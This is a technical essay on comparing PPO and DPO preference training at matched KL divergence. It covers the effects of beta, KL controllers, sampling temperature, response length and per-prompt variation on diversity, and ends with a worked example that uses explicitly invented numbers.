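Training statistics are not a reliable way to choose a checkpoint. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between win rate and accuracy on preference pairs, and the loss was also a poor guide to win rate. They give a small example in which two very different models have the same loss. A prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains only two comparisons. The first response beats the second in one and loses to it in the other. A model that splits evenly between the first two responses minimises the DPO loss, but so does a model that almost always gives the third. If the reference model gives all three equally often, the first model has an entropy of 0.69 nats at a KL of 0.41, and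 the second has almost no entropy at a KL of nearly 1.10. Choosing the DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss therefore does not determine its KL or its diversity.

### The same beta at different KLs

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that DPO, IPO and SLiC each apply a standard binary classification loss to the gap between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. On a summarisation task, they compared these methods with three new losses of the same type. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps.

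All six losses had similar curves of win rate against KL, with similar peaks at a similar KL, but they reached those peaks at different values of β. IPO's squared loss and a truncated version of it did best at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. (For DPO, the paper elsewhere gives about 1 as the best value overall.) DPO needs a larger β to limit KL by the same amount because, unlike IPO, it has no target gap. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that IPO ended at a lower KL than DPO under the same constraint.

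Even for a single loss, β sets only a range of KLs. With DPO, a β of 0.01 let the model reach very large KLs, and a β of 100 kept it close to the starting model. Between those extremes, the points from neighbouring values of β formed one curve, so several combinations of β and training time led to the same KL and win rate. Tang and colleagues didn't check whether models with the same KL and win rate were equally diverse.

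Keeping to a precise KL is difficult because offline losses restrain the model only on responses in the dataset. In the runs where KL and the squared gap on the dataset rose together, the squared gap went from about 0.03 to 3 while KL went from about 0.3 to 32 nats. The correlation weakened as the model moved further from the starting model.

### Steering PPO towards a target KL

Equal β doesn't guarantee equal KL between two PPO runs either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. The researchers' solution was the controller that Lambert describes. At each step it computes

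$$e=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e)$$

β changes by at most 2% a step, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. This avoids sudden jumps in β, but KL can overshoot its target before β rises enough to bring it back down.

A KL controller can also damage a run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compares PPO with and without one. Without KL control, PPO reached a high reward at a very high KL. With an adaptive controller that started from a β of 0.05, the reward began to drop midway because the model had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. A checkpoint from the second half of such a run might match the target KL and still represent PPO badly.

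*Pixelis* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, uses a more elaborate controller that also responds to accumulated past error and to how fast KL is changing. The controller keeps KL between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token, so the KL of a whole response still varies with its length.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts DPO's β for each training pair by estimating how the model would behave if β were slightly different. The estimate needs no extra computation because DPO already runs both the trained model and the reference model on every pair. Researchers would still have to measure the trained model's KL, so the simplest way to match the methods is to steer PPO close to the target KL and then search the saved DPO checkpoints for one with the same measured KL.

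### How beta and temperature changed PPO's diversity

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured diversity before and after PPO in four models. Each model wrote 10 responses to each of 2,000 prompts at temperature 1. The table gives the results for Reddit summaries, with the paper's similarity scores converted to embedding distances.

| Model | β | Embedding distance before PPO | After PPO | Fall | Gain in reward |
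|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.05 | 0.462 | 0.298 | 36% | 1.42 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.05 | 0.456 | 0.240 | 47% | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.303 | 33% | 1.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 0.435 | 0.334 | 23% | 1.01 |

The model with the largest β lost the least diversity and gained the least reward. The models also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it agrees with a direct test on Gemma-2B. When Sun and colleagues raised β from 0.05 to 0.075, diversity increased and reward fell, though they show these results only in a bar chart without exact values. Kirk and colleagues tested a much wider range of β and found that diversity fell as β rose. Neither paper plots diversity against KL, so it is hard to say why they disagree.

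Sun and colleagues also raised the sampling temperature during training from 0.8 to 1.0, which increased diversity moderately, but less than changing β did. The temperature used to sample PPO's training responses can therefore affect the model's diversity, separately from the temperature used in later testing.

The paper's own method adds a reward for tokens whose effect on the text a small network predicted poorly. On Gemma-2B, it raised the embedding distance between summaries from 0.298 with ordinary PPO to 0.328, with a slightly higher reward. The comparison was at equal β, so part of the gain could come from a difference in KL.

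Their training curves for Gemma-2B suggest that the choice of checkpoint could affect the comparison. Under ordinary PPO, variety of wording fell early and stayed low while the reward improved. If KL kept rising during that time, diversity would drop steeply at low KL and change little at higher KL. Two methods might then differ greatly in diversity at 2 nats but look equally diverse at 10.

### Longer responses have more room for KL

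Models with the same total KL divergence can differ greatly in KL per token if their responses differ in length. Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO and DPO models averaged 16 and 104 tokens per response. If both were at 6 nats, the KL per token would be 0.38 nats for PPO and 0.06 for DPO.

Preference training often changes response length, which itself adds to the KL. Suppose one in ten of the reference model's responses is longer than 200 tokens. A trained model whose responses are always that long, but which is otherwise unchanged, has a KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If training instead restricts the model to one theme that makes up a tenth of the reference model's responses, and changes nothing else, the KL is also 2.3 nats. Two models can therefore have the same KL even though only one of them is confined to a single theme.

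Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log ratio of each response sampled from DPO on its number of tokens. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models held to a smaller KL. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL constraint relies more on simple features of the preferred responses. If so, a comparison at 1 or 2 nats might mostly measure how each method changes length. They also found that adding a length penalty to DPO shifted its curve of win rate against KL, so a gap between PPO and DPO could depend on whether either used one.

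One remedy is to compare only the first 50 tokens of every response. The KL of these openings is the sum of the contributions from the first 50 positions, and researchers can compute diversity on the same text. This comparison would miss any variety that appears later, so they should also report results for whole responses.

### KL at one temperature and diversity at another

Researchers usually compute KL from the model's unmodified probabilities, which correspond to temperature 1. Many then measure diversity at a lower temperature or with nucleus sampling, as Karouzos and colleagues did. Two models with the same KL at temperature 1 may have different KLs under those settings.

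Suppose a reference model outputs 16 hobbies equally often, each a single token. After training, model C outputs only four of them, equally often. Model D outputs gardening 71% of the time, and the other 15 hobbies share the remaining 29% equally.

| Model | KL at temperature 1 | Entropy at temperature 1 | Entropy at temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| D | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.25 |

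Lowering the temperature has no effect on model C, because its four answers are equally likely, but it raises gardening's share of model D's answers from 71% to 96%. Nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.7 would leave model D with only gardening, while model C would keep three of its four answers.

A KL logged during training can also come from different sampling settings than the diversity scores. During PPO training, Sun and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.8 from the 50 most likely tokens, but they used temperature 1 for their main diversity tests and nucleus sampling for their story-writing test.

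The solution is to measure the KL of the distribution that produces the responses. Researchers can apply the temperature and cutoff to the trained model's probabilities, then use samples from the resulting distribution to estimate its KL from the reference model at temperature 1. The reference model should have no cutoff, because the KL would be infinite if it excluded even one token that the trained model could produce.

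### Averages over prompts

Models with the same average KL can also differ in how their KL varies across prompts, as in the earlier comparison of best-of-16 with PPO. Suppose a reference model has 800 equally likely answers to every prompt. Model E keeps 40 equally likely answers to each prompt, so its KL is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, on every prompt. Model F keeps all 800 answers on half of the prompts and only two equally likely answers on each of the others, so its KL is 0 on the first half and 6.0 nats on the second. The two models have the same average KL and the same average entropy.

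The two models would get very different diversity scores. Model E gives about 13 different answers in 16 responses to a prompt. Model F gives almost 16 different answers on the untouched prompts and two on the others, for an average of about 9.

Plotting KL and diversity separately for each prompt would show this. The plots require many responses per prompt, but a diversity test with 16 responses already provides most of the data needed.

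### A worked comparison at 6 nats

The following invented numbers describe one PPO run and one DPO run from the same reference model, with three saved checkpoints each. KL and diversity are measured with the same sampling settings.

| Checkpoint | KL (nats) | Embedding distance | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, first | 3 | 0.40 | 52% |
| PPO, second | 5 | 0.34 | 58% |
| PPO, final | 7 | 0.28 | 60% |
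| DPO, first | 4 | 0.42 | 55% |
| DPO, second | 8 | 0.34 | 60% |
| DPO, final | 14 | 0.24 | 56% |

At a KL divergence of 6 nats, DPO is more diverse than PPO, with a distance of 0.38 against 0.31. Both values are linear interpolations, halfway between the checkpoints at 4 and 8 nats for DPO and at 5 and 7 nats for PPO. The final checkpoints give the opposite ranking, with 0.24 for DPO and 0.28 for PPO, but DPO's final model has twice PPO's KL divergence from the reference model and is past its best win rate.

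The same interpolation gives win rates of 59% for PPO and 57.5% for DPO, so some of DPO's extra variety might be worse responses. DPO reaches 59% at about 7.2 nats, where its embedding distance is 0.36, so it would still be more diverse than PPO at the same win rate, though by less than at equal KL. If it weren't, a developer would have little reason to prefer it.

Linear interpolation between checkpoints is risky when they are far apart. If diversity falls quickly at first and then levels off, the true value lies below the line, and DPO's 4-nat gap allows a larger error than PPO's 2-nat gap. Saving checkpoints at fixed KLs instead of fixed steps would help. Gao and colleagues found that PPO's KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no penalty. A run at 1 nat after 100 steps would be at about 4 after 200 and 9 after 300, so saving every 100 steps would skip 6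 nats. The saved checkpoints should cover a range of KLs, since the ranking at 6 nats may not hold at 2 or 12.

One run per method is also too few. If the interpolated distances had a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, the difference between methods would have a standard error of about 0.04 even with three seeds each, and DPO's lead of 0.07 would be inconclusive. Because seeds also differ in KL, researchers should interpolate each run to 6 nats before averaging. An error in KL matters less here, because a KL estimate that was off by one nat would change DPO's distance by only 0.02.

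Before training, researchers would therefore need to fix the target KLs, seeds, sampling settings, maximum response length and tuning effort allowed for each method. For every checkpoint, they should publish the summed KL with its standard error, the spread of KL across prompts, the average length, the entropy, the diversity scores and a quality score from a judge not used in training. They should include checkpoints past their peak so that readers can match the methods at another KL or at equal quality.
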